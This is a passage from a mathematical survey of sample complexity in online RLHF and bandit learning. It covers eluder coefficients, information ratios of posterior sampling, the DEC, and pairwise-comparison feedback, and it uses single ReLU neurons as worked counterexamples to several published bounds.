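where k is the preference-based GEC, Π is the class of policies, and R limits how far the logarithm of a response's probability may move from its value under the reference policy. For log-linear policies, whose probabilities are proportional to exp(⟨φ(x,y),θ⟩/β) with fixed d-dimensional features φ, they show that k is at most of order d, up to logarithms. Such policies correspond to rewards that are linear in fixed features.

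Their experiments use networks with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to which this calculation does not apply, and a somewhat different algorithm from the one in the theorem. Three iterations of training from Zephyr-7B-SFT with the optimism term gave a length-controlled win rate of 24.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 22.2% for iterative DPO without the term. This is some evidence that optimism helps in practice, but we can infer little from it about the size of k for such networks.

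The factor e^(2R) comes from the flat ends of the sigmoid, where comparisons carry little information. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) replaces it with a polynomial. Its algorithm needs on the order of k·R⁷·log(|F|/δ)/ε² samples to come within ε of the best policy, where R is now the largest reward. The main theorem is for linear rewards, and the extension to a general class F takes k as given. So neither paper's guarantee includes a value of k for a reward with even one ReLU neuron.

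*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) uses the sequential extrapolation coefficient, which is closely related to the GEC but has a different kind of bound that does not require a linear reward.

Most other guarantees for online RLHF use measures closer to the original eluder dimension. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) uses an eluder coefficient from Tong Zhang's 2023 textbook. Its definition has almost the same inequality as the GEC's, but the actions can be arbitrary points instead of best actions. The packing makes this coefficient at least about N/(4λ) for the threshold neuron and N/(10λ) for the zero-threshold neuron, where λ is the constant that the definition adds to each round's past error. Allowing arbitrary actions is therefore enough to make the coefficient exponential for a neuron whose GEC is polynomial.

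*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) also takes the worst case over all sequences of policies, and its worked example is a linear reward. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) bounds an eluder dimension for preferences that are bilinear in the features of the two responses, using the same kind of argument as for linear rewards. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) allows penalties other than the usual KL divergence and proves a regret bound that grows only logarithmically with T. However, the bound has a factor of the eluder dimension of the reward class, which is exponential for both neurons.

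## The information ratio of posterior sampling

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling after William Thompson, who proposed it in 1933, explores through randomness instead of optimism. The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the reward class, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each reward. In each round it draws one reward function from the current posterior and plays that function's best action. It therefore plays each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far.

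Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, bound the algorithm's regret by comparing the regret in each round with the information gained in that round. Their bound is on Bayesian regret, which is the expected regret averaged over the prior on the true reward function.

### Regret per unit of information

Let A\* be the best action under the true reward function. The learner does not know A\*, so it treats A\* as random. Given the data before round t, let g_t be the expected regret of that round, and let I_t be the mutual information between A\* and the round's outcome, meaning the action together with the observed reward. I_t is the amount by which the learner expects the entropy of A\* to fall. The information ratio is

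Γ_t = g_t² / I_t.

If it is small, the learner has large regret only in rounds that teach it a lot about the best action.

Suppose that Γ_t never exceeds Γ. Then g_t ≤ √(Γ·I_t), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Regret ≤ √( Γ · T · Σ_t E[I_t] ).

By the chain rule for mutual information, the sum is the total information that all T rounds provide about A\*. This cannot exceed the entropy H(A\*) under the prior, so

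Regret ≤ √( Γ · H(A\*) · T ).

The bound has the same form as the one for optimistic learning, with Γ in place of the eluder dimension and the entropy H(A\*) in place of log |F|. With K actions, the entropy is at most log K, and it is smaller if the learner already has a good idea which action is best. For 22,000 equally likely actions, the entropy is about 10. If the prior gives one of them probability 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly, the entropy is about 0.16.

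The derivation requires the bound on Γ_t to hold in every round, so the ratio must be small under every posterior the data can produce, not just under the prior, which applies only in the first round.

### Bounds by the number of actions and by rank

Let p(a) be the posterior probability that a is the best action, and define

D(a,b) = E[ f(a) | A\* = b ] − E[ f(a) ],

the change in the expected reward of a if the learner were told that b is best. Given the data, the learner's action and A\* are independent and have the same distribution p. This leads to

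g = Σ_a p(a)·D(a,a) and I ≥ 2·Σ_{a,b} p(a)·p(b)·D(a,b)².

The inequality follows from Pinsker's inequality when observed rewards lie between 0 and 1. The regret depends only on the diagonal of the table D, while the information depends on every entry. With K actions, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives g² ≤ K·Σ_a p(a)²·D(a,a)², so the ratio is at most K/2 under every posterior. If instead the mean rewards lie in [0,1] and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, the factor 2 in the first inequality becomes 2/5 and the bound on the ratio becomes 5K/2.

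*An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (Dong and Van Roy, 2018) sets out the proof for linear rewards, which also uses the fact that the squared trace of a matrix is at most the matrix's rank times the sum of its squared entries. The proof applies this to the matrix with entries √(p(a)·p(b))·D(a,b), whose trace is the regret. For a linear reward, D(a,b) is the inner product of a with a vector that depends only on b, so the rank is at most d and the ratio is at most d/2, however many actions there are.

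ReLU can raise the rank of this table up to the number of actions. In the sphere packing, each neuron outputs zero at every direction except its own, so the table is nearly diagonal.

### The threshold neuron

Suppose the prior is uniform on the packed directions θ₁, …, θ_N, the threshold is 1/2 and the Gaussian noise has variance 1. Posterior sampling draws some θ_i and earns 1/2 if θ_i is the true weight vector and 0 otherwise, so its expected regret is (1/2)·(1 − 1/N).

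The information is at most the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the observed reward and pure noise. This divergence is (1/2)²/2 = 1/8 if the draw is correct and 0 otherwise, so the information is at most 1/(8N). The ratio is therefore at least

2N·(1 − 1/N)²,

about 44,000 for d = 160 and 1.4 × 10²¹ for d = 768. For rewards between 0 and 1/2, the general upper bound is 2.125·N, so on this prior posterior sampling does almost as badly as it would with N unrelated actions.

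### The neuron without a threshold

For the zero-threshold neuron, let the prior be uniform over all unit vectors. The drawn direction θ′ is nearly perpendicular to the true θ, and ⟨θ,θ′⟩ is close to Gaussian with variance 1/d. The expected reward is about 0.4/√d, so the regret is close to 1. The variance of relu(⟨θ,θ′⟩) is about 0.34/d. With unit Gaussian noise and a weak signal, the information is about half the variance, or 0.17/d. The ratio is then close to 5.9·d, or about 4,400 for d = 768 after a small correction. The same calculation gives 2d for linear rewards, so removing the negative half roughly triples the ratio.

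This calculation does not apply after a few rewards, because the posterior is no longer uniform. A rank argument covers the other posteriors, but with a worse exponent. Draw θ and θ′ independently from any posterior and write x = ⟨θ,θ′⟩. Let b(θ′) be the expected reward of playing θ′. Let R be the expected regret, the average of 1 − b(θ′), and let V be the average of (relu(x) − b(θ′))². The information is at least 2V/5, so we need a lower bound on V.

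1. The matrix with entries x − b(θ′) has rank at most d + 1, and its diagonal entries are 1 − b(θ′). The average of (x − b(θ′))² is therefore at least R²/(d+1). It exceeds V only because of pairs with negative x, and by at most three times the average of x⁻ = relu(−x).
2. Split the actions by whether b(θ′) is above or below a level s. One of the two groups accounts for at least half the regret, and we apply step 1 to that group alone, with R/2 in place of R.
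3. If it is the group below s, the average of x⁻ is at most that of relu(x), as in the calculation for the generalized eluder coefficient (GEC), and so at most s + √V. If it is the group above s, every pair with negative x contributes more than s² to V, so the average of x⁻ is at most V/s².

With s = R²/(24(d+1)), these steps give V ≥ R⁶/(9216·(d+1)³). This bound is enough when R is above some constant. When R is below 1/132, almost all of the posterior lies near one direction. ReLU leaves the inner products between vectors within 45 degrees of that direction unchanged, so if these vectors cause at least half the regret, V is at least R²/(4(d+1)). Otherwise, the remaining vectors have total probability at least R/2 and predict clearly different rewards for actions near that direction, so V is at least a constant times R.

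The information ratio of the zero-threshold neuron is therefore at most of order d³ under every posterior. The constant is in the trillions, so this bound shows only that the ratio grows at most polynomially in d. It has not been proved that the ratio is of order d for every posterior, as it is for the uniform one.

The proof relies on the learner being able to play θ′ itself. If the learner can play only the actions (v, 1)/√2 from the earlier slice, a uniform prior on the weight vectors (θ_i, −1/2)/√(5/4) gives a regret of about 1/√10 and information of at most 1/(20N), so the ratio is again about 2N.

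### Learning the best action only roughly

A uniform prior over the sphere gives A\* infinite entropy, so the bound √(Γ·H(A\*)·T) is infinite even when Γ is small. An action near A\* earns almost the same reward, so the learner does not need to know A\* exactly.

Dong and Van Roy divide the parameters into cells such that the best action for one parameter loses at most ε under any other parameter in its cell. They compare posterior sampling with an imaginary "compressed" version that draws a cell and then one of at most two representatives from it. They choose the representatives so that the compressed version provides no more information about the true cell, and so that its regret is lower by at most ε. This gives

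Regret ≤ √( Γ · I(θ;ψ) · T ) + εT,

where ψ is the cell containing the true parameter θ and Γ is the ratio of the compressed version. For linear rewards on the unit ball, (1 + 1/ε)^d cells suffice, and the regret is at most d·√(T·log(3 + 3√(2T)/d)). That is within a factor of about √(log T) of the best possible rate. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025) obtains the same rate with better constants inside the logarithm.

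The compressed ratio is hard to calculate for non-linear rewards. Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits*, keep the ordinary ratio and round the parameter only when they bound the total information. In their problem the reward is 1 with probability σ(β⟨a,θ⟩) and 0 otherwise, where β sets the steepness. If θ_ε is θ rounded to within ε, then

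Regret ≤ √( Γ · T · ( H(θ_ε) + εβT ) ).

The same argument works for the zero-threshold neuron with unit Gaussian noise, where the correction is Tε²/2 instead of εβT. With ε = 1/√T, the total information is at most d·log(1 + 2√T) + 1/2. Since Γ is at most of order d³, the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling is at most of order d²√T, up to logarithmic factors, under every prior.

#### Claims that the packing contradicts

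Some published bounds on the ratio are too small to hold for neurons. Dong and Van Roy state that if the mean reward is φ(⟨a,θ⟩) for an increasing function φ with slope at most C, and the noise has a fixed known distribution, the ratio is at most 2C²d. But an increasing φ can be arbitrarily close to relu(x − 1/2), for which the packing makes the ratio exponential. One step of the proof incorrectly replaces the noise in an observed reward with an independent copy, although the reward depends on the original noise.

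They also conjecture a bound of d/2 for logistic rewards at every β. Their evidence is a simulation with 100 random actions and parameters in 2 to 20 dimensions, and such a random sample is unlikely to contain a large packing. Gouverneur and colleagues claim to prove a bound of (9/2)·d/α², where α is the inner product ⟨a,θ⟩ of the least favourable θ with its best action a.

A packing gives a counterexample to both bounds. In d + 1 dimensions, take the actions (θ_j, 1)/√2 and the parameters (θ_i, −3/4)/(5/4). The inner product is about 0.14 if i = j and at most −0.14 otherwise, so α is about 0.14. Set β = d = 768. The right action (j = i) then almost always earns 1, while a wrong one earns 1 with probability below 10⁻⁴⁶. Over N/2 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁰ rounds, no algorithm finds the right action with probability noticeably above one half, so the regret is at least of order 10²⁰, whereas the theorem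 would limit it to about 2 × 10¹⁵.

The flawed step in that proof treats a factor that varies with θ as constant. The claim may still hold for α = 1, when the learner can play every unit-length parameter as an action. Gouverneur and colleagues set out to improve an earlier analysis that used the "fragility dimension", the largest number of parameters such that each one's best action has a negative inner product with every other parameter. This number is at most d + 1 for unit vectors that are their own best actions, but at least N for the packing just described.

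### What a small DEC guarantees

By minimax duality, the game that defines the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) has the same value, under mild conditions, if the opponent moves first and announces a prior over models. A small DEC therefore guarantees a good reply to every prior. If we take the prior's average model as the reference, the average squared Hellinger distance is at most the mutual information I between the model and the observed reward. So for every prior and every γ, some distribution over actions satisfies

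regret ≤ dec_γ + γ·I.

If dec_γ is at most C/γ, choosing γ to balance the two terms gives a squared regret of at most about 4C·I. Some sampling rule therefore has an information ratio of at most about 4C, where I measures information about the whole model. For unit-length neurons, the best action determines the model, so this is the same as information about A\*.

One such rule applies to the zero-threshold neuron. Let m be the posterior mean of θ and D the posterior average of ‖θ − m‖², which is at most 1. The learner plays m rescaled to unit length with probability 1 − D, and otherwise plays one of the 2d coordinate directions ±e_i at random. By the earlier DEC calculation, the regret is at most 2D and the mean squared difference in rewards is at least D²/(4d). With unit Gaussian noise, the ratio is therefore at most 40d under every posterior. For posterior sampling, we have only a bound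 of order d³.

For the threshold neuron with a uniform prior on the sphere, every action has regret close to 1/2 and gives information of at most e^(−d/8)/8. Every rule for choosing actions therefore has an information ratio of at least about 2e^(d/8), or 970 million for d = 160.

The rule that duality provides may differ from posterior sampling, which only plays actions that are best under some reward function. In the earlier example, one of A actions is worth 1 and the rest are worth 1/2, and log₂A extra actions reveal the best one's number. With a uniform prior, posterior sampling has regret of about 1/2 and gains at most 1/(8A) in information, so its ratio is about 2A. A learner that plays one of the extra actions has a higher average regret of 3/4 but gains about 1/32 in information, so its ratio is about 18.

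#### The disagreement coefficient

In their 2021 paper on the DEC, Foster and colleagues also use the disagreement coefficient to bound what posterior sampling achieves in the dual game. For an action drawn from a distribution ρ, let P be the probability that some function in the class differs from the reference by more than Δ at that action, while its mean squared difference from the reference under ρ is at most ε². The coefficient is the largest value of P·Δ²/ε² over the scales considered. If ρ is the distribution of actions that posterior sampling plays, then its regret minus γ times the information is at most of order Δ plus the coefficient times log²(γ)/γ. The eluder dimension bounds this coefficient, which gives their bound on the DEC in terms of the eluder dimension.

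For the zero-threshold neuron with a reference neuron of unit length, the coefficient is at most 4d when ρ is uniform on the sphere. This holds because two neurons with weights θ and θ̄ differ by at most ‖θ − θ̄‖ at any action, and their mean squared difference is at least ‖θ − θ̄‖²/(4d).

For other distributions the coefficient can be exponential. Suppose the posterior is uniform on the weight vectors (θ_i, 1)/√2, which are also the actions that posterior sampling plays. The class contains neurons that are zero at all but one of these actions, which raises the coefficient to about N. But under this posterior all the inner products between weights and actions are non-negative, so the problem is in effect linear and the ratio is of order d. The coefficient is larger because it also depends on functions that have zero probability under the posterior. The theorem therefore does not give a polynomial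 bound for all posteriors, even for this neuron.

### Concave rewards

Researchers applied the dual argument to concave rewards before the DEC was named. *Bandit Convex Optimization* (2015) proved regret of order √T in one dimension with modified Thompson sampling. *Multi-scale exploration of convex functions and bandit convex optimization* (Bubeck and Eldan, 2016) extended this rate to d dimensions, with a factor polynomial in d, by bounding the information ratio of a distribution designed to explore the function at many scales.

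Unmodified posterior sampling does not work in general. Bakhtiari, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2025), in *Thompson Sampling for Bandit Convex Optimisation*, show that it has Bayesian regret of order √T in one dimension but "can fail catastrophically" in high dimensions. The packing provides a simple example of such a failure. The earlier concave function g_k equals 1/2 at θ_k, 0 at every other packed direction and at most 1/2 everywhere. Add a tiny linear term, so that the reward is

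f_k(a) = g_k(a) + η·⟨θ_k, a⟩,

and let the learner play any action in the unit ball. The unique best action under f_k is θ_k. With a uniform prior on k, posterior sampling plays only packed directions, and as η shrinks the problem becomes the one it faced with the threshold neuron. Its information ratio is about 2N, and its regret over the first N/2 rounds is at least about N/8, or 2,700 for d = 160. Yet the action a = 0 earns 1/2 whatever k is and has a regret of only η per round. The DEC is polynomial here, but posterior sampling never plays the actions between the peaks.

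Posterior sampling works when the reward is a concave function of a single inner product. Bakhtiari and colleagues prove Bayesian regret of order d^(5/2)·√T, up to logarithmic factors, for losses that are an unknown convex, non-decreasing function of ⟨θ,a⟩. Their bound covers the reward 1/2 − relu(⟨θ,a⟩ − 1/2), the negated threshold neuron, whose eluder dimension is exponential.

*Thompson Sampling for Non-Monotone Convex Ridge Bandits* removes the requirement that the function be non-decreasing, which raises the factor to d^(9/2). The proof uses the maximum size of a set of rewards in the class for which playing the best action of one reveals almost nothing about the others. The threshold neurons of the packing form such a set of size N, as do the functions f_k. If each reward is concave in a single inner product, such a set has at most 3(d+1)² − (d+1) − 1 members, and some have d(d+1).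 With the paper's published constants, the regret bound at d = 768 becomes informative only after about 10⁴⁰ rounds.

Neither paper settles whether posterior sampling succeeds on narrow concave networks with several neurons. It still might, because the functions f_k, like the g_k, are minima over exponentially many terms. Better bounds for general concave rewards will probably also need other methods, because Bakhtiari and colleagues prove that the standard information-ratio argument cannot improve on the known rate of d^(3/2)·√T.

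### A fixed true reward

In RLHF there is one true reward function, and a bound on Bayesian regret guarantees little about the regret under that function if the prior gives functions like it very low probability. *On the Suboptimality of Thompson Sampling in High Dimensions* (2021) shows how much larger the regret for a fixed parameter can be than the Bayesian regret. In its example, the learner chooses between two disjoint paths of m = d/2 edges each, and the reward of a path is the sum of its edge rewards. Each edge has mean reward 1 on the better path and 1 − Δ/m on the other. For this fixed parameter, the regret of Thompson sampling grows exponentially with d, although the reward is linear.

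The reason is that the random errors in the m sampled edge rewards largely cancel in their sum, so the sampled value of a path stays close to its estimate. The learner then nearly always plays the path with the higher estimate. If it starts with the wrong path, the expected time before it tries the other one is exponential. Such cases are rare enough under the prior that the Bayesian regret remains small. Feel-Good Thompson sampling avoids this weakness by giving extra weight to functions with a high maximum.

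### Posterior sampling in RLHF

*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* analyses posterior sampling with human comparisons. In each round, the algorithm draws a value function from the posterior, follows the best policy for it, and asks a person to compare the result with one from the previous round's policy. The Bayesian regret bound depends on the Bellman eluder dimension, not the information ratio. This dimension is exponential for both test neurons, so the theorem gives no useful bound even for the zero-threshold neuron, on which posterior sampling with direct rewards needs only polynomially many rounds.

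The bound also requires a completed class, which contains the original functions and every posterior the algorithm could produce. A linear class remains linear after completion. For a finite class, T comparisons can produce 2^T different data sets and as many posteriors. The logarithm of the class size can then reach T·log 2, which makes the regret bound no better than the trivial one. The paper leaves open which other classes remain manageable. For neural classes, completion cannot help, because it only adds functions.

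Information-directed sampling, also by Russo and Van Roy, chooses the distribution over actions with the smallest information ratio in each round. It would find the revealing actions in the binary-digit example and the central action a = 0 in the concave one. An RLHF learner, however, would have to use a posterior over large networks to estimate how much each possible response would reveal about the best one. The algorithm also cannot use informative responses that the model is unable to write. On the slice, where the zero-threshold neuron behaves like one with a threshold, every sampling rule has an exponential information ratio.

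## When only pairwise comparisons are observed

So far the learner has seen a noisy reward for each action, but in RLHF it sees only which of two responses a person preferred. A decision is now a pair of actions (a, a′), and the observation is one bit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a wins with probability σ( f(a) − f(a′) ). We define the regret of a pair as the average shortfall of its two actions from the best one. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* uses the sum instead, which is twice as large.

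Adding a constant to f changes neither the win probabilities nor the regret, so the learner does not need to know the absolute level of the reward. But a pair (a, a) gives a fair coin flip under every reward function, so the learner learns nothing by showing its favourite action twice. With direct rewards, it could learn from playing its favourite action, and the 1/γ bound for the threshold neuron with references from the class relied on this.

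### The DEC with hidden rewards

Foster, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making*, extend the DEC to problems in which the learner earns a reward but never sees it. Their framework covers a version of partial monitoring, the study of learning from feedback that need not reveal the reward. A model M now has two separate parts, a distribution of observations for each decision π and a reward function f_M. With π_M the best decision under M, the constrained DEC becomes

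dec_ε(𝓜, M̄) = min over p and q, max over M in 𝓜, of E_{π∼p}[ f_M(π_M) − f_M(π) ], subject to E_{π∼q}[ H²( M(π), M̄(π) ) ] ≤ ε².

The learner explores with q and draws its final decision from p, so this version concerns the quality of the final decision. Setting p = q gives the version for regret over all rounds. In our case, π is a pair of responses and H² compares two Bernoulli distributions.

When the learner observes rewards, a model that resembles M̄ at π must also assign π a similar mean reward. This can fail when rewards are hidden, because two models can give the same distribution of observations at π but different mean rewards. The upper and lower bounds on the final decision's regret are also further apart. If the constrained DEC is of order ε√C, about C·log|𝓜|/Δ² rounds are enough to reach regret Δ, but the lower bound is only of order C/Δ. Foster and colleagues show that this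 gap is at most quadratic in general, apart from log|𝓜| and other logarithmic factors, and that no measure based only on the reward functions and the pairwise Hellinger distances can close it. A quadratic gap does not affect whether the number of rounds is polynomial or exponential in d.

The regret argument for Estimation-to-Decisions still works because it requires estimates only of what the learner observes. For rewards in [0,1], the slope of σ lies between 0.197 and 0.25 at every possible reward gap. The squared Hellinger distance between two predictions for the same pair is therefore between 1/26 and 1/16 of the squared difference between their predicted gaps f(a) − f(a′).

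### The two neurons under comparisons

For the threshold neuron with b = 1/2, two actions outside the cap around θ both have reward 0, so they tie and the comparison is a fair coin. Take the zero reward as the reference model and draw θ uniformly from the unit vectors. The chance that either action lies in the cap is at most 2e^(−d/8). If one does, the gap is at most 1/2 and the squared Hellinger distance at most 1/64. Hence

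dec_γ ≥ (1/2)·(1 − e^(−d/8)) − (γ/32)·e^(−d/8).

For d = 160 this stays above 0.2 until γ is over 4 billion. The direct argument also applies to comparisons. Each comparison tests two actions, and until one of them falls in the cap, every comparison is a fair coin flip. With probability at least 1/2, none of the learner's actions falls in the cap during the first e^(d/8)/4 comparisons, or about 120 million for d = 160. Even after trying an action in the cap, the learner could not tell right away, since the best action beats a zero-reward one only 62% of the time.

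This also limits what we can conclude from neural-reward regret bounds stated only in terms of T. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) fits a network to comparisons with a cross-entropy loss and proves that, under certain conditions, regret grows more slowly than T. Such a bound can still be exponential in d, and must be if the class contains all threshold neurons.

For the zero-threshold neuron, comparing an action with its opposite removes the ReLU entirely. The derivation is our own, not a published result. Since relu(z) − relu(−z) = z,

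P( a beats −a ) = σ( relu(⟨θ,a⟩) − relu(−⟨θ,a⟩) ) = σ( ⟨θ,a⟩ ).

This is exactly logistic regression with a linear score. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) connects comparisons under linear scores to linear bandits, and the same connection now applies to a non-linear reward.

The DEC bound follows as before. Let m_i be the log-odds that the reference model gives to e_i beating −e_i. These lie between −1 and 1, even if the reference is a mixture of neurons. The learner rescales m to unit length and shows that action twice with probability 1 − α. Otherwise it compares e_i with −e_i for a random i. The regret of the favourite action is at most ‖θ − m‖², and an exploring comparison gives information of at least ‖θ − m‖²/(26d) on average. With α = 26d/γ,

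dec_γ ≤ 26d/γ for every γ ≥ 26d.

The bound was 4d/γ with direct rewards, so it is 6.5 times larger with comparisons. At d = 768, the regret bound becomes informative after about 600 million comparisons, instead of 90 million direct rewards.

The information ratio behaves similarly. When posterior sampling draws both actions independently from the posterior, its ratio under a uniform prior is about 4N for the threshold neurons of the packing and about 12d for the zero-threshold neuron. These are roughly twice the values for direct rewards with unit Gaussian noise. If the learner instead mixes playing its favourite action with comparing opposite actions, the ratio for the zero-threshold neuron is at most 52d under every posterior.

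All of this requires the action set to contain opposite actions. The slice of actions (v, 1)/√2 does not contain the opposite of any of its actions, and the zero-threshold neurons that act as threshold neurons on this slice again produce ties almost everywhere.

Concave rewards should also remain tractable. If the learner compares two nearby points a + δu and a − δu, the first wins with probability close to 1/2 + δg/2, where g is the slope of the reward in direction u. The comparison is a noisy measurement of the slope, which many algorithms for concave rewards need. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (2026) develops a general reduction that transfers guarantees from online convex optimization to comparison feedback.

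### When rewards span a wide range

The factor of 6.5 depends on rewards being in [0,1]. Some questions have one correct answer, which raters prefer nearly every time, and the Bradley–Terry model can represent this only with a large reward gap. The slope of σ at a gap z is 1/(e^z + 2 + e^(−z)), so if rewards span an interval of length R, the slope at the largest gap is only about e^(−R).

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the exponential dependence on the reward range R to one step in the regret proofs. The data limit the error in predicted win probabilities, and the proofs divide that error by the slope of the function that maps reward differences to win probabilities to bound the error in reward. In the worst case, this multiplies the error by about e^R. Because the error falls as one over the square root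 of the number of comparisons, reaching the same accuracy then takes about e^(2R) times as many comparisons.

Suppose two good answers have rewards 9 and 10, and the learner compares each with a poor answer of reward 0. The answer with reward 9 loses about 123 times in a million, and the answer with reward 10 loses about 45 times. Finding out which is better with 95% confidence takes about 75,000 comparisons of each. If the learner instead compares the two good answers with each other, the better one wins 73% of the time, and the majority result of 11 comparisons is right about 95% of the time.

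Regret bounds often absorb this factor into a constant. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* proves a bound that is polynomial in κ, the inverse of the smallest slope, and gives κ = 2 for the logistic curve. That value is wrong because the logistic curve's slope never exceeds 1/4, so κ is at least 4. For responses whose total rewards lie between 0 and H, κ is about e^H.

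Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, prove Bayesian regret of order H^(3/2)·√(T·log K), with no factor of e^H, where K is related to a covering number. However, their algorithm chooses policies using an information term that includes the hidden rewards as well as the comparison. The learner never sees those rewards, so the same information can count again in every round, and the usual entropy limit on the total information does not apply. Without a separate argument that bounds this total, the result is weak evidence that the exponential factor disappears.

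Exponential dependence on d and exponential dependence on R have different causes. The dependence on d arises for the threshold neuron because almost all pairs tie and the learner cannot find one that doesn't. The dependence on R arises because a wide reward range can make the outcome of a comparison nearly certain, even when there are only two known candidates and no search is needed. A better opponent solves the problem of near-certain outcomes but does not help the learner find a pair that doesn't tie.

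Comparisons under a particular reward may not reach the flat part of σ. If we multiply the zero-threshold neuron by R = 10, a random direction and its opposite in 768 dimensions typically differ in reward by only about 0.36. At that difference, the slope of σ is 0.24, close to its maximum.

(The exponential factor in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* has another cause, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.)

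### Choosing a better opponent

Chen and colleagues remove the exponential factor by improving the opponent in stages. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, runs for about R stages. Within each stage, one fixed policy supplies the second response in every comparison. The learner fits a reward function to the data, with a bonus for functions that predict a high win rate against this opponent, and trains its policy on the fitted function. Its policy at the end of the stage becomes the next opponent.

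The proof depends on a conversion from win rates to rewards. Let y\* be the best response and y′ the opponent's. If y is at most 1 better than y′, then

f(y\*) − f(y) ≤ 20R · [ P(y\* beats y′) − P(y beats y′) ].

Once the opponent is good, a small loss in win rate therefore means a small loss in reward, with a factor of R instead of e^R. A poor opponent is still useful, because if y\* almost always beats it, a policy with nearly the same win rate against it must be better than the opponent by a constant amount. Each stage therefore reduces the opponent's shortfall by about 1 on most prompts, until the shortfall is at most 1.

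Ignoring constants, the resulting factor of R⁷ in the number of samples is smaller than e^(2R) only when R exceeds about 6.6. At that value, the best response beats the worst about 735 times for each loss. At R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million and e^(2R) is about 485 million.

The theorem assumes that the reward lies in a known finite class, the KL penalty is very small, and the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference policy is bounded. Its most restrictive assumption is that the win probability itself is linear in d fixed features of the prompt and the two responses. Even the logistic model σ(⟨θ,a⟩) violates this, since no finite set of fixed features can represent it for all θ.

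The extension to general reward classes depends on a generalized eluder coefficient for win rates. For the threshold neuron, the packing again makes this coefficient exponential in d. Let one packed direction be the opponent's response and another the true weight vector. Each of the other packed neurons then overestimates its own action's win rate by 0.122 and makes no error on the earlier actions. The coefficient is therefore at least about 0.015·N, which is 330 for d = 160 and 10¹⁹ for d = 768, so removing e^R does not remove the exponential dependence on d.

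Chen and colleagues also test how the choice of opponent affects a language model with 8 billion parameters. They run iterative DPO, drawing the second response from either the current policy or the initial one. After three iterations, the models beat the initial model in 91.2% and 89.4% of cases, respectively. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts but small. In their main experiments, SE-POPO reaches a length-controlled win rate of 40.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 36.1% for iterative DPO. But the implementation draws both responses from the current policy, so these results do not test the staged opponents in the theorem.

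#### Regret during training

The guarantee for SE-POPO covers the policy it returns, not the reward lost along the way. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, bound the total regret of both responses instead. Their algorithm, SI-CDB, takes as its first response a the best one under the fitted reward r₁. It then searches over all responses b and all rewards r that still fit the data, and picks the pair that maximizes

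2r(b) − r₁(b) − 2r(a).

If r₂ is the reward function it picks, these coefficients ensure that the summed regret of a and b is at most the error of r₁ in the gap between a and b, plus twice the error of r₂ in the same gap. Both errors concern the comparison the rater makes. When these errors are small, both responses are nearly optimal, so their true gap is also small and the comparison falls on the steep part of the curve. Bounding only the first response's regret would not be enough, because comparing a good response with a poor one still gives a nearly certain outcome.

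Rounds with large errors can still have a slope near e^(−R), but their number grows only logarithmically with T when the complexity measure does. For linear rewards in [−B, B], so that R = 2B, the regret bound is

d·√(BT) + d²B²/σ′(2B)², up to logarithmic factors.

Zhang and colleagues remove the exponential factor from the term that grows like √T, but the other term in their bound is of order d²B²·e^(2R), so the number of comparisons needed to reach the √T rate still grows exponentially with R. For R = 10 and d = 768, the bound stays above the trivial one until about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ comparisons.

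For general reward classes, the bound uses the localized eluder dimension, computed from errors in the predicted preferences. This dimension is exponential for both test neurons, as with direct rewards, because we can pair each action in their long eluder sequences with one fixed packed action. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound even for the zero-threshold neuron, although comparing opposite actions reduces learning that neuron to ordinary logistic regression.

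## Bounds that hold for any network

The threshold neuron is hard to learn because the learner has exponentially many unrelated responses to try. If each prompt has only a few candidate responses, a bound on how much exploration is needed holds for every network. A similar bound holds if all the policies the learner considers give largely the same responses. In both cases, the estimation complexity still depends on the network.

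### A few candidates per prompt

Suppose that each prompt x arrives with K candidate responses, for example K = 8 samples from the current model. The learner picks one and observes a noisy reward in [0,1]. We measure its regret against the best of the K candidates. Let f̂(a) be the estimated reward of candidate a, let b be the candidate with the highest estimate, and let gap(a) = f̂(b) − f̂(a). Inverse gap weighting picks candidate a with probability

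p(a) = 1 / ( λ + 2γ·gap(a) ),

where λ is the number between 1 and K that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With γ = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and a larger γ favours those with high estimates. If γ = 100 and the estimates are 0.9, 0.85 and six times 0.5, the learner picks the first candidate 84% of the time, the second 9% of the time and each of the others about 1.2% of the time.

Abe and Long introduced this rule in 1999, and Foster and Rakhlin built the algorithm SquareCB on it in 2020. SquareCB is a form of Estimation-to-Decisions. A regression method produces f̂, and inverse gap weighting chooses among the new prompt's candidates. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Microsoft's Azure Personalizer and Meta's Pearl library both include SquareCB.

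The key inequality holds for any estimates f̂ and any true rewards f\*. If a\* is the best candidate and e(a) = f̂(a) − f\*(a) is the estimation error, then

E_{a∼p}[ f\*(a\*) − f\*(a) ] ≤ K/γ + γ·E_{a∼p}[ e(a)² ].

To prove it, write the regret as the sum of E[gap(a)], E[e(a)] and f\*(a\*) − f̂(b), and bound each term.

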